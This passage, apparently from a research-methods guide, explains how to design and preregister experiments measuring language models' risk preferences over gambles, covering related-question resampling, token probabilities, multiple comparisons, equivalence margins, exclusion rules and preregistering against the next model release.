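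The answers to the 24 versions of a gamble are related, so the analysis has to treat each gamble, rather than each answer, as the unit. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles related questions by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm. The same check would work here with two batches of answers to the same prompts.

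Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeats. At a temperature of zero, a model that slightly favours the gamble gives the same answer as one that strongly favours it. If the model answers with a single token and the token probabilities are available, reading them directly removes the answer noise and still shows how strongly the model favours the gamble.

Pilot data can show where extra measurements would help most. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8% of the variation in safety scores, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Those proportions are no guide to this experiment, because choices between gambles need no judge and wording may matter much more.

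### Fixing the rules in advance

Four features have 15 possible effects, counting each feature alone and every combination. If none were real, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result. The researcher should therefore name the few comparisons that matter before collecting the data, and treat any other finding as something to test in a later experiment.

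The plan should also state what counts as no difference. Ash's diagnosis depends on the lottery and the copy having the same value, and a small experiment could easily miss a real gap between them. The researcher might decide beforehand that a gap under $1 is negligible, then conclude that the values match only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −$1 and $1.

Experiments on models need such rules even more than experiments on people, because trying another prompt is so easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports the results of running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could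 have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which versions to report. Vaccaro recommends publishing the exact prompts, settings and exclusion rules before the experiment, and disclosing how many prompts the researcher tried in pilot tests.

In the gamble experiment, the exclusion rules would cover refusals, unreadable answers and models that fail the competence screen. If a model often refuses to choose when there is real risk, how cautious it appears could depend on whether the researcher drops the refusals, counts them as choices of the sure amount or asks again. A researcher who picks a method after seeing the results may unintentionally favour the one that gives the most striking result.

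A published plan is weaker protection against p-hacking when the researcher can already run the experiment. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose fixing the analysis first and running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In about 73% of cases, a combination that produced a false positive on one model did not produce one on the next.

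This works less well when the question is about a particular model. If Cedar misreads percentages and its successor doesn't, both results may be correct. The researcher could instead publish the rules for generating gambles and draw the numbers afterwards. New numbers protect against a set of gambles that happens to favor one result, but not against a prompt chosen because it gives the desired answer, so the plan should include several prompts.

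A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. Atta-Duncan fixed the hypotheses and the parser before comparing models, but the parser was faulty. The paper reports the planned analysis, acknowledges that this analysis partly tested the parser, and presents the corrected scores separately. It calls the plan "protocol-fixed" rather than preregistered because Atta-Duncan had not deposited it in a public registry.
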